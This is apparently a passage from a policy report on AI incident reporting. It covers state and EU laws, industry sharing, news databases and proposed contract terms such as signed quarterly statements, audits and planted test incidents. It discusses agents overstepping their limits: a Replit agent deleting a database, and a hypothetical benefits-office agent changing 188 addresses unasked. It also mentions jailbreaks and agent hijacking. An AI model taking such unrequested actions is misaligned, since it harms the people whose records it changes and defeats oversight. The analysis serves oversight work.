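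A code of practice from July 2025 gives that phrase specific deadlines. Companies that sign it promise to send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve an incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. They also promise to describe the chain of events and analyse the cause, which the American state laws don't require. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, so it must meet the duty in some other way. The code's deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches could arguably have applied to the Hugging Face break-in.

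| Rule | First report due | Recipient | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | California's Office of Emergency Services | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours after reasonable belief | New York's Department of Financial Services | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| EU, high-risk systems | 15 days after awareness, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | National authority | Commission proposed a delay to as late as December 2027 |
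| EU, general-purpose models, under the code | 15 days, 10 for a death, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 2 for critical infrastructure | AI Office | In force since August 2025 |

EU authorities must keep what they receive confidential, and the AI Office does not appear to have published a count either.

An older American law requires online companies to report apparent images of child sexual abuse to a national clearing house when they become aware of them, however few the images. OpenAI sent 947 such reports in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025. OpenAI had gained users, let more of its products accept images, and expanded its reviewing, so the rise does not show how much abuse increased. But the figures show that an AI company can detect and report one kind of misuse on a large scale when the law defines it precisely and sets no minimum harm for reporting.

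### Companies and testers that share privately

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that all its members had agreed to share information about threats, worrying capabilities and flaws in their models. The members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement focuses on dangers to public safety and national security, such as help with biological weapons or advanced cyberattacks.

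This is probably the best channel for warning other developers about a jailbreak, because a method that works on one company's model often works on another's. A competitor's safety team also knows how to handle the exact wording, which would be dangerous to send to thousands of customers. But the Forum hasn't published a reporting deadline or the number of reports, and its members don't have to share the reports with their customers. If AI companies report more through a voluntary programme than under a contract clause, as some defence contractors do, they could know a great deal about one another's failures that their customers never learn.

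Government testers can examine the models more closely. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) access to major new models before and after release. The British institute has similar arrangements.

In September 2025, OpenAI said the American testers had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Combined with a known method for hijacking agents, the flaws would have let an attacker take over a user's session in about half of attempts. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. It also said the British testers had sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

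These agreements provide evidence that does not depend on a company noticing its own failures. But they have no incident trigger, and the public learns about most findings only if the company or the institute decides to publish them.

Vendors' threat reports describe real misuse. A report can explain in detail how one fraud worked, and other companies can use it to look for similar accounts. But the vendor chooses which cases to publish, and often publishes them months after acting on them.

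### Incidents that reach the news

The AI Incident Database, a public collection that began in 2020, is built mostly from news stories. Stanford University's annual AI Index counted 233 incidents in it for 2024, up 56% from 149 in 2023. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents in news articles, so both sources can record incidents that vendors haven't acknowledged.

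The main weakness of incident records drawn from news reports is that journalists choose what to cover. In 1996, the sociologists John McCarthy, Clark McPhail and Jackie Smith measured this kind of bias for demonstrations in Washington by comparing police permits with coverage in two newspapers and on three television networks. Most demonstrations got no coverage, and size was the best predictor of which ones did. News of AI failures is probably biased in a similar way towards large and dramatic cases. To measure that bias, researchers would need an equivalent of the police permits, such as a company's full list of confirmed failures.

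Fame also affects which incidents get recorded. Replit's deletion of Jason Lemkin's database became news partly because Lemkin was a well-known investor who wrote about it as it happened. An office worker who loses a room booking has no such audience. A deepfake of a politician is likely to enter a database, but a plain letter in a bank's name will not unless somebody discovers that a model wrote it. The AI Incident Database also relies heavily on English-language reporting, so a low count for a country may reflect the language of its newspapers more than the performance of its AI systems.

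The database's editors wrote in 2024 that they have trouble dating some incidents and deciding whether many similar harms are one incident or several. If an assistant deletes bookings at ten agencies, one editor could record one incident and another ten. An annual rise of 56% could partly reflect such decisions and the growing number of journalists who cover AI.

### What a contract can add

The table compares which failures each channel would normally bring to light.

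| Channel | Misbehaviour, such as a deleted booking | Jailbreak | Misuse, such as the bank letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Only with death, injury, catastrophe or dangerous deception | Only if it leads to such harm | Hardly ever, except for weapons of mass destruction |
| EU duties | Only with serious harm | Only with serious harm | Only with serious harm |
| Frontier Model Forum | Dangerous capabilities, among members | Yes, among members | Serious threats, among members |
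| Government testers | In tests | In tests | No |
| Vendors' threat reports | Rarely | When it is part of a misuse case | Yes, in cases the vendor selects |
| News databases | If the victim goes public | If somebody publishes it | If victims learn that a model was involved |
| GSA clause | Probably, if government data is lost | If it exposes government data, or a change weakened the safeguards | No |

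No channel reliably covers misbehaviour that does modest harm. If an agent deletes 212 files, the incident is far below the threshold of any of these laws, and a journalist is unlikely to write about it. A contract can require a report on it because the customer and vendor can choose what triggers a report.

A contract can also require reports from companies the laws don't cover. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't require anything from a company that trains a smaller model, or from an integrator that builds a booking assistant on somebody else's model, because neither has trained a frontier model. Yet the integrator decides which files the assistant can open and whether it must ask before deleting them, and these settings may be why the assistant failed. Perhaps only the integrator and its customer have seen them.

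SB 53 also has a gap for government customers, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". If a federal agency's lawful use of a model ended in disaster, the developer could argue that California had no right to a report, but a contract with that agency could still require one.

The GSA clause makes little use of this reach, because its incident duty seems to cover only government data. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy and says California will need to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. Contracts that require reports on a broader range of incidents could supply some of the information the law leaves out.

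Contracts work worst when the person harmed is not a party to them. The people who receive the bank letters have no agreement with the vendor. They may report to California or New York, whose portals are meant to accept reports from the public, but they cannot name the model that wrote the letters. Even if they could, California's office is required to review reports from developers but is not required to review those from the public. Hugging Face was in a better position because it had its own security staff. According to KQED, they detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own test.

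### Duplicate reports and independent lists

A large AI vendor might have to report one disaster to a contracting officer, CISA, California, New York and the AI Office. Companies already complain about this kind of duplication in cybersecurity, where several more rules are pending. If each report took eight hours, the upper end of DoD's estimate for its own form, five reports would take 40 hours. That is very little work after an incident that killed 50 people. But if all five recipients required a report on every deleted file, 200 incidents a year would occupy about four full-time employees.

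Such duplication is rare for now, because the laws cover catastrophes and the GSA clause mostly covers lost or stolen data. It would become more common if California lowered its threshold.

Overlap between two lists of incidents can help an overseer find missing reports, but only if different parties compile the lists. Suppose a vendor reports the same 30 incidents to California and New York. The two-list formula gives 30 × 30 / 30, or 30 incidents, which suggests that nothing is missing. There could still be 300, because an incident that the vendor overlooked or concealed would be missing from both lists. Comparing the lists could still reveal that the vendor gave the two states different accounts of the same event.

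Comparing the vendor's reports with an agency's own records, such as a calendar log, is a much better check. The EU's rules for high-risk systems could allow a similar comparison, since both the provider and the customer must inform the authority of incidents. But the customer must also inform the provider, so to measure coverage, the authority would have to know which incidents the provider found itself.

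Confidentiality makes these comparisons difficult, because an agency cannot request California's or New York's reports under public records law. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential AI safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. This would help New York notice when California had received a report that New York had not, but it would not reveal an incident that the developer had kept from both states.

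SB 53 lets California designate a federal rule with equivalent or stricter reporting standards and allow developers to follow it instead, even if that rule does not require them to report to the state. This would spare developers from reporting the same incident twice. California would lose very little evidence if the federal agency shared the reports it received, but otherwise the state might know less than it does now.

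## Contract terms that would make AI incident reports better evidence

No law requires companies to report most ordinary AI failures, so what an overseer learns about them depends heavily on contract wording. Better wording would help most in the months when no report arrives, because an overseer can currently conclude very little from the lack of one.

### What silence tells an overseer

Suppose an agency believes there is a 30% chance that its AI assistant will have a reportable failure in any given quarter. A quarter passes without a report. Perhaps nothing went wrong, which had a 70% chance of happening. Or there was a failure and nobody reported it. If coverage is 20%, the chance of that was 0.3 × 0.8, or 24%. The chance that the silent quarter contained a failure is therefore:

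**0.24 / (0.70 + 0.24) ≈ 26%**

The silence has barely changed the agency's estimate. With 90% coverage, the same calculation gives 4%.

| Coverage | Chance of a failure in a silent quarter | Chance of at least one failure in a silent year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 76% |
| 20% | 26% | 69% |
| 50% | 18% | 54% |
| 90% | 4% | 15% |

The table assumes at most one failure per quarter and no connection between quarters.

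In practice the agency does not know the coverage. If it considers 20% and 90% equally likely, one quarter without reports should raise its belief in 20% from 50% to 56%, and four such quarters should raise it to 73%. A long period without reports is therefore partly evidence that the reporting does not work. To learn more from such a period, the agency needs contract terms that raise coverage or let the agency measure it.

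### Events that an engineer can recognise

Defence contractors disagreed about what it meant for an intrusion to "affect" information. An AI contract can avoid some disputes of this kind by listing events that an engineer could identify from a log, such as a model changing, deleting or sending something without a user's request. An example next to each event would also help, because "the assistant cancels another team's booking to free a room" is easier to apply than a phrase about data integrity.

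The contract also needs to specify how to count a recurring failure. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists this as an unresolved problem. A workable rule is to file one report per cause and state in it how many times the failure occurred.

A long list of events could produce too many reports. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) warns that broad or ambiguous reporting duties can discourage companies from taking part or produce large amounts of poor data. It proposes starting with mandatory reports of narrowly defined, severe events and leaving milder ones to voluntary reporting. That suits a national system, but a contract limited to severe events would miss the modest failures that no other channel collects. As a compromise, a contract could require a full report on serious events and only a quarterly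 count of minor ones, such as a deleted booking that staff restored the same day.

Any list will omit failures that nobody has thought of, so users need a way to raise a concern without deciding whether it is an incident, as GSA's March draft proposed. People often notice failures that software misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of failures in cloud services for generative AI, in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents and automatic monitors reported the rest. Yet they found that only six of the 11 AI developers' published safety frameworks they surveyed explicitly described a channel for reports.

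The channel should also accept near misses, events that could have done harm but did not. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes near misses among its criteria for judging a country's incident reporting. Many concerns will be trivial, and somebody has to read them. A form limited to what the user wanted, what the model did and when would keep the work manageable, provided a copy goes to the overseer as well as the vendor.

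### A short notice, then a full report

Department of Defense contractors seldom updated their first incident reports, so an AI contract should require a short notice of facts the vendor can look up, then a full report by a fixed date.

Sidhu and colleagues propose a similar system, in which the recipient gives the first report a number that links it to later ones and the software timestamps each report. Reporters mark every answer as known, estimated or unknown. These labels would have helped GAO, which could not tell whether a contractor had left a field empty because it did not know the answer or because it had not looked.

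Contracts can set shorter reporting deadlines for more severe incidents. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests a range from 24 hours for the most severe to 15 days for the mildest. But a vendor must judge the severity before it has investigated. A simple test is whether the failure is still happening. If an agent may still be deleting files, for example, the customer needs to know the same day.

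The time limit for reporting an incident should start at the first reasonable suspicion, as it does under Visa's rules for stolen card data. For AI, this could be when an employee reads a complaint or a flagged conversation and cannot rule out an event that the contract lists as reportable. A vendor could then delay the start by leaving complaints unread, so the contract should also start the time limit five working days after a complaint arrives, even if nobody has read it. This five-day rule would not work for automatically flagged conversations, because a detector can produce thousands of false alarms a month. The vendor can instead report how many flagged conversations it has not read.

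Vendors will object that early notices are often wrong and a customer or court may hold the errors against them. The contract can let a vendor correct or withdraw a notice without penalty, but it cannot bind a court in a third party's lawsuit.

### From counts to rates

The number of incident reports can rise while the rate of reported failures falls. If an agency receives 14 reports about its assistant in one quarter and 28 in the next, but the assistant's workload grows from 100,000 tasks to 400,000, reports per 100,000 tasks fall by half, from 14 to 7. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a raw count combines how readily people report, how much they use the system and how often it does harm. Usage figures let the agency adjust for the amount of use, but it still needs a measure of reporting coverage to account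 for how readily people report.

Estimates of the number of cases also depend on what each entry contains. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Some of the 2025 entries described many cases at once, so the estimate for that year ranged from 10,014 to 110,025 cases.

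California has long required companies that test self-driving cars to report the miles they drive and how often a human took over. An AI vendor could similarly report the number of tasks for each model version and type of use. Vendors can produce these figures easily because they already meter usage for billing. The figures can reveal how busy an agency is, so the agency may have to keep them confidential. Counting the actions that change something is often better than counting conversations, because ten thousand short answers give an agent less opportunity to do damage than one night of unsupervised work.

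### A signature under "nothing to report"

A vendor that reports no incidents may have looked for failures and found none, or it may not have looked. Health authorities address this problem in polio surveillance with "zero reporting", in which clinics send in a form even when they have seen no suspected cases, so a missing form shows that a clinic has stopped reporting.

A contract could require a similar statement each quarter, signed by a senior manager. The closest precedent in GSA's clause is the subcontractor attestations mentioned in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, but these only confirm compliance and don't have to cover whether anything went wrong.

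A signed statement about incidents should say how many complaints and flags the vendor received, how many of them people read, and which logs the vendor checked. The best argument against signed statements is that lawyers will otherwise reduce them to "we are not aware of any incident", which an inattentive company can sign truthfully. "We read 940 of 1,000 flags and found no reportable event" is much better evidence. A false number is also easier to disprove than a false claim of ignorance, and a vendor that knowingly gives a false number to a federal agency could face a case under the False Claims Act.

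### Records, audits and planted incidents

A customer that keeps its own log of what an AI agent did can compare it with the vendor's reports. The defense clause and GSA's March draft set a 90-day retention period, which is short for errors that surface slowly. A wrong pension record may go unnoticed until the annual review, so keeping logs for two years would be safer for actions that change official records.

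A list of actions often won't be enough to explain a failure. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) divide the information an investigator needs into activity logs, documentation of the system and information about the tools the agent used. Some of it is sensitive, including users' prompts and the workings of commercial models. Ezell and colleagues would let companies attach it to a report or keep it for investigators who ask. The second option suits contracts better because vendors will resist routinely handing over trade secrets. Crowell & Moring point out that GSA's June draft already exempted trade secrets from its documentation duties.

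Audits can test how well a vendor classifies the events it detects. An auditor might randomly sample 200 of 10,000 flagged conversations that the vendor had closed as harmless. If four turn out to be reportable, the vendor has probably missed about 200 reportable ones in total, though with a sample this small the true number could be anywhere from 80 to 500. Reading 200 conversations takes a few days, which is much less work than searching a company's whole network for an old intrusion. The auditor will still miss everything the detector did not flag, and needs permission to read the conversations, which data protection terms may forbid.

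**Planted test incidents** come closest to measuring coverage directly, because the overseer knows how many there were. For years, airport scanners have sometimes added the image of a weapon to the picture of a passenger's bag to test whether the screener reports it. In 2015, according to press reports, undercover testers got banned items past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

To test an AI vendor, the overseer could open ordinary-looking accounts and plant three kinds of incident. A tester could use a known jailbreak, or have the model write a fraudulent letter to customers of an invented bank. The third kind, misbehaviour by the model itself, is harder to stage because a model told to misbehave is following instructions. The tester can instead alter dummy records using the agent's account, leaving a log that looks as if the agent had acted alone.

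If the vendor reports 13 of 20 planted incidents, coverage is about 65%, but because of chance the true rate could be anywhere from 43% to 82%. If it reports 65 of 100, the range narrows to 55% to 74%. A single agency may not be able to afford 100 tests, so it makes sense for a group of customers to run them together.

The vendor must agree in advance to tests of whether it notices and reports incidents, without learning their dates or the accounts used, and an independent person should hold a sealed list of them. The overseer reveals each test once the vendor files a report or the deadline passes, so that the vendor does not warn other customers about an attack that never happened. No AI contract seems to include such a term. The closest is GSA's March draft, which included a right to run undisclosed tests on the live system, but those tests would have measured how the model behaved, not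 whether the vendor noticed and reported it.

The main doubt about planted incidents is whether they resemble real ones. Testers can plant only failures they have thought of, and a vendor has little to lose by reporting a fake fraud but may hesitate to report a real one if it could lose customers. If staff can recognise the tests, they will report them all, and the test will overstate coverage. It is therefore safest to treat the measured coverage as an upper limit on coverage of real failures of the same type. A poor result is easier to interpret than a good one, since a vendor that misses most of the planted letters is probably missing most of the real ones too.

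### Who receives the reports and what they may do with them

Besides handling cyber incidents, the Department of Defense's Cyber Crime Center receives certain reports about restricted telecommunications equipment under *DoD RFO Deviation Part 40* and notifies the contracting officer. An AI contract could likewise name one recipient for incident reports that knows how models work and sees reports from many customers. *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (Robusto, 2025) proposed that Congress set up a voluntary national hub, which could take this role if it existed.

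The recipient would need money. Gailmard and colleagues note that the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million for 2024, while the AI company Anthropic received $4 billion from a single investor. The recipient would also need a way to have reporting deadlines enforced, which the Cyber Crime Center lacked. The recipient could send a quarterly list of overdue reports to each contracting officer, who would impose the penalties.

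Companies are more willing to report incidents when the body that collects the reports does not also enforce the rules. In the United States, pilots and other aviation staff can report safety problems in confidence to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes names from the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days usually escapes a fine or suspension, but accidents and crimes do not qualify. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) compares reporting in nine industries and calls this system the gold standard for voluntary reporting to a body without regulatory power.

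That system protects individuals who volunteer information, so it is an imperfect model for a company with a contractual duty to report. European aviation is a closer model. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites an EU regulation that combines mandatory and voluntary reports, removes identifying details and protects reporters from punishment for honest mistakes. This suggests that a duty to report can coexist with lenient treatment.

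An AI contract could guarantee that reporting an incident promptly will not by itself count against the vendor, and impose a large penalty for hiding one. Both terms would give the vendor more reason to report. Customers may fear that a careless vendor could excuse any failure by reporting it, so the protection should cover the report but not the failure. The customer could still switch off a dangerous agent, demand repairs and recover its losses, but could not add a penalty or a poor rating because the vendor reported the incident.

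Wei and Heim warn that reporting systems need opposite designs for learning from failures and for punishing them, so few systems do both. *Beyond Training* (2026) makes a related point about aviation, which separates airlines, regulators and accident investigators. Without that separation, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. A contract cannot create an independent investigator, but it can keep reports away from officials who might use an admission of inaccuracy to pressure a vendor over politics.

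### A specimen clause

The draft below combines these terms. The numbers are starting points for negotiation, and a lawyer would need to add definitions.

1. **Events.** The vendor must report when the model (a) changes, deletes, sends or discloses anything without a user's request or beyond its permissions, (b) yields to a jailbreak that works repeatedly, or (c) helps a user commit fraud or another serious crime. The duty covers events at other customers if the same failure could occur in this service. The vendor need not name those customers. Minor events that staff reverse within a day may go into the quarterly statement instead.
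2. **Concerns.** Any user may report a concern without classifying it. The vendor must send a copy to the Recipient, a technical body named in the contract.
3. **Clock.** Time runs from when an employee first has reason to suspect an event, or from five working days after a complaint about it arrives, whichever is earlier.
4. **Reports.** The vendor must notify the customer and the Recipient within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the failure may be continuing. It must send a full report within 30 days of the notice, and must mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown.
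5. **Quarterly statement.** A senior manager must sign a statement of usage, reportable events, and flags and complaints received and read. If there were no events, the statement must describe the search.
6. **Records.** The vendor must give the customer a log of every action an agent takes, which the customer may keep for two years. The vendor must preserve the related instructions and transcripts for one year, unless data protection terms require earlier deletion.
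7. **Checks.** The Recipient may plant up to 20 test incidents a year and have an auditor review closed flags.
8. **Consequences.** The customer may not penalise the vendor for making a prompt report. If the vendor knowingly conceals an event or signs a false statement, it must pay 20% of the annual contract value and the customer may terminate. The vendor must place the same duties on any subcontractor that runs or monitors the model.

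### One case: an agent in a benefits office

A benefits office uses an agent to draft letters to claimants. The integrator that built it gave it a caseworker's permissions, so it can also edit records. The agent finds that some addresses differ from those in an old database and changes 188 of them, although nobody asked it to.

Nobody notices until the following Monday, when a claimant phones to say that her cheque has not arrived. The caseworker sees the agent's name in the claimant's record history and files a concern, which takes two minutes. An employee of the integrator reads the concern on Tuesday and cannot explain the change, which starts the notice period. Because the agent may still be editing records, the notice is due on Wednesday. It contains the model version, the agent's permissions and the transcript for this one claimant. The integrator marks the cause as unknown and the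 number of affected records as "at least one".

The office then searches its own log and finds 188 address changes with no matching request. The integrator searches its transcripts and finds only 150, because it checked just one of the two model versions in use. Without the office's log, the full report would have missed the other 38 changes and left those claimants with the wrong address.

The Recipient advises two other offices that use the same product to remove the agent's permission to edit records. One of them finds 40 changes in its own records. This warning may be more useful than anything else in the report, and the offices would not have received it if the notice had gone only to a contracting officer.

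Thirty days later, the full report identifies the cause. The integrator's standing instructions included "keep claimant details accurate", and the agent applied this to records it had opened only to write a letter. If the integrator had withheld those instructions, investigators might have blamed the developer's model. The integrator rewrites the instructions, makes the agent ask before any edit, and repeats the same task 1,000 times without another unrequested change.

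Seventeen claimants received late payments. Staff corrected the other 171 addresses in time, so most of the events were near misses. A clause that required reports only for serious harm might have produced none. According to the quarterly statement, the agent wrote 47,000 letters, so it made 4 unrequested changes per 1,000 letters, a rate the office can compare with the next quarter's.

The integrator owes no penalty for its report, but it has to compensate the office for the cost of the late payments. The clause was weakest in the week before the phone call, when every term depended on somebody noticing the problem. If the agent had changed only the records of people who seldom phone, the first chance to catch the changes would have been the search done for the quarterly statement.

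### Who can obtain such terms

A town council that pays $50,000 a year for a chatbot will have to accept the vendor's standard terms. If the specimen clause cost $3 million a year in staff, audits and legal advice, no vendor would offer it to a customer paying $50,000. A large bank or hospital group may get some items, such as logs and a 72-hour notice, because its contract is bigger and its regulators already require it to control its suppliers. Planted incidents and reports about other customers would be much harder to get.

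The US federal government has the most leverage, but even its leverage is limited. GSA made substantial concessions between its March draft and the October clause, yet the head of the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, told Will that parts of the final version could still keep technology companies out of the public market. Negotiations can also end badly. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which Burr & Forman trace to an ultimatum from the department, the government was willing to lose a leading model and Anthropic was willing to lose the government's business.

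Agencies are more likely to get reporting terms if they buy together. In September 2026 GSA reached a 27-month agreement with OpenAI that gives agencies discounted access to ChatGPT models (Jamison, 2026, *GSA, OpenAI Reach OneGov Deal for Discounted ChatGPT Access*). A buyer that can negotiate a discount for many agencies could also ask for reporting terms, perhaps in exchange for a smaller discount. If 200 agencies spend $500,000 each, the $3 million cost of the specimen clause is 3% of the $100 million total. If one of those agencies bought alone, the clause would cost six times as much as its contract.

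A pool of agencies also produces better evidence. Suppose an agent makes a serious error once in 100,000 tasks and each agency gives it 20,000 tasks a quarter. A single agency will see an error about once every five quarters, too rarely to reveal a trend. The pool's 200 agencies together can expect 40 errors a quarter, and they can share the cost of 100 planted incidents.

With pooling, a weak clause applies to everyone in the pool. Heavy reporting duties can also drive out small vendors. PSC warned GSA that the agency's June draft could disproportionately burden small businesses. A pool could require the first four items from every vendor and the rest only from those with large contracts.

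Customers outside the pool could benefit if the agreement let the Recipient pass on warnings without names. The town council would then receive warnings about the benefits agent without having negotiated anything. Vendors might accept this more readily than a separate clause for every customer, since they would write each report only once.
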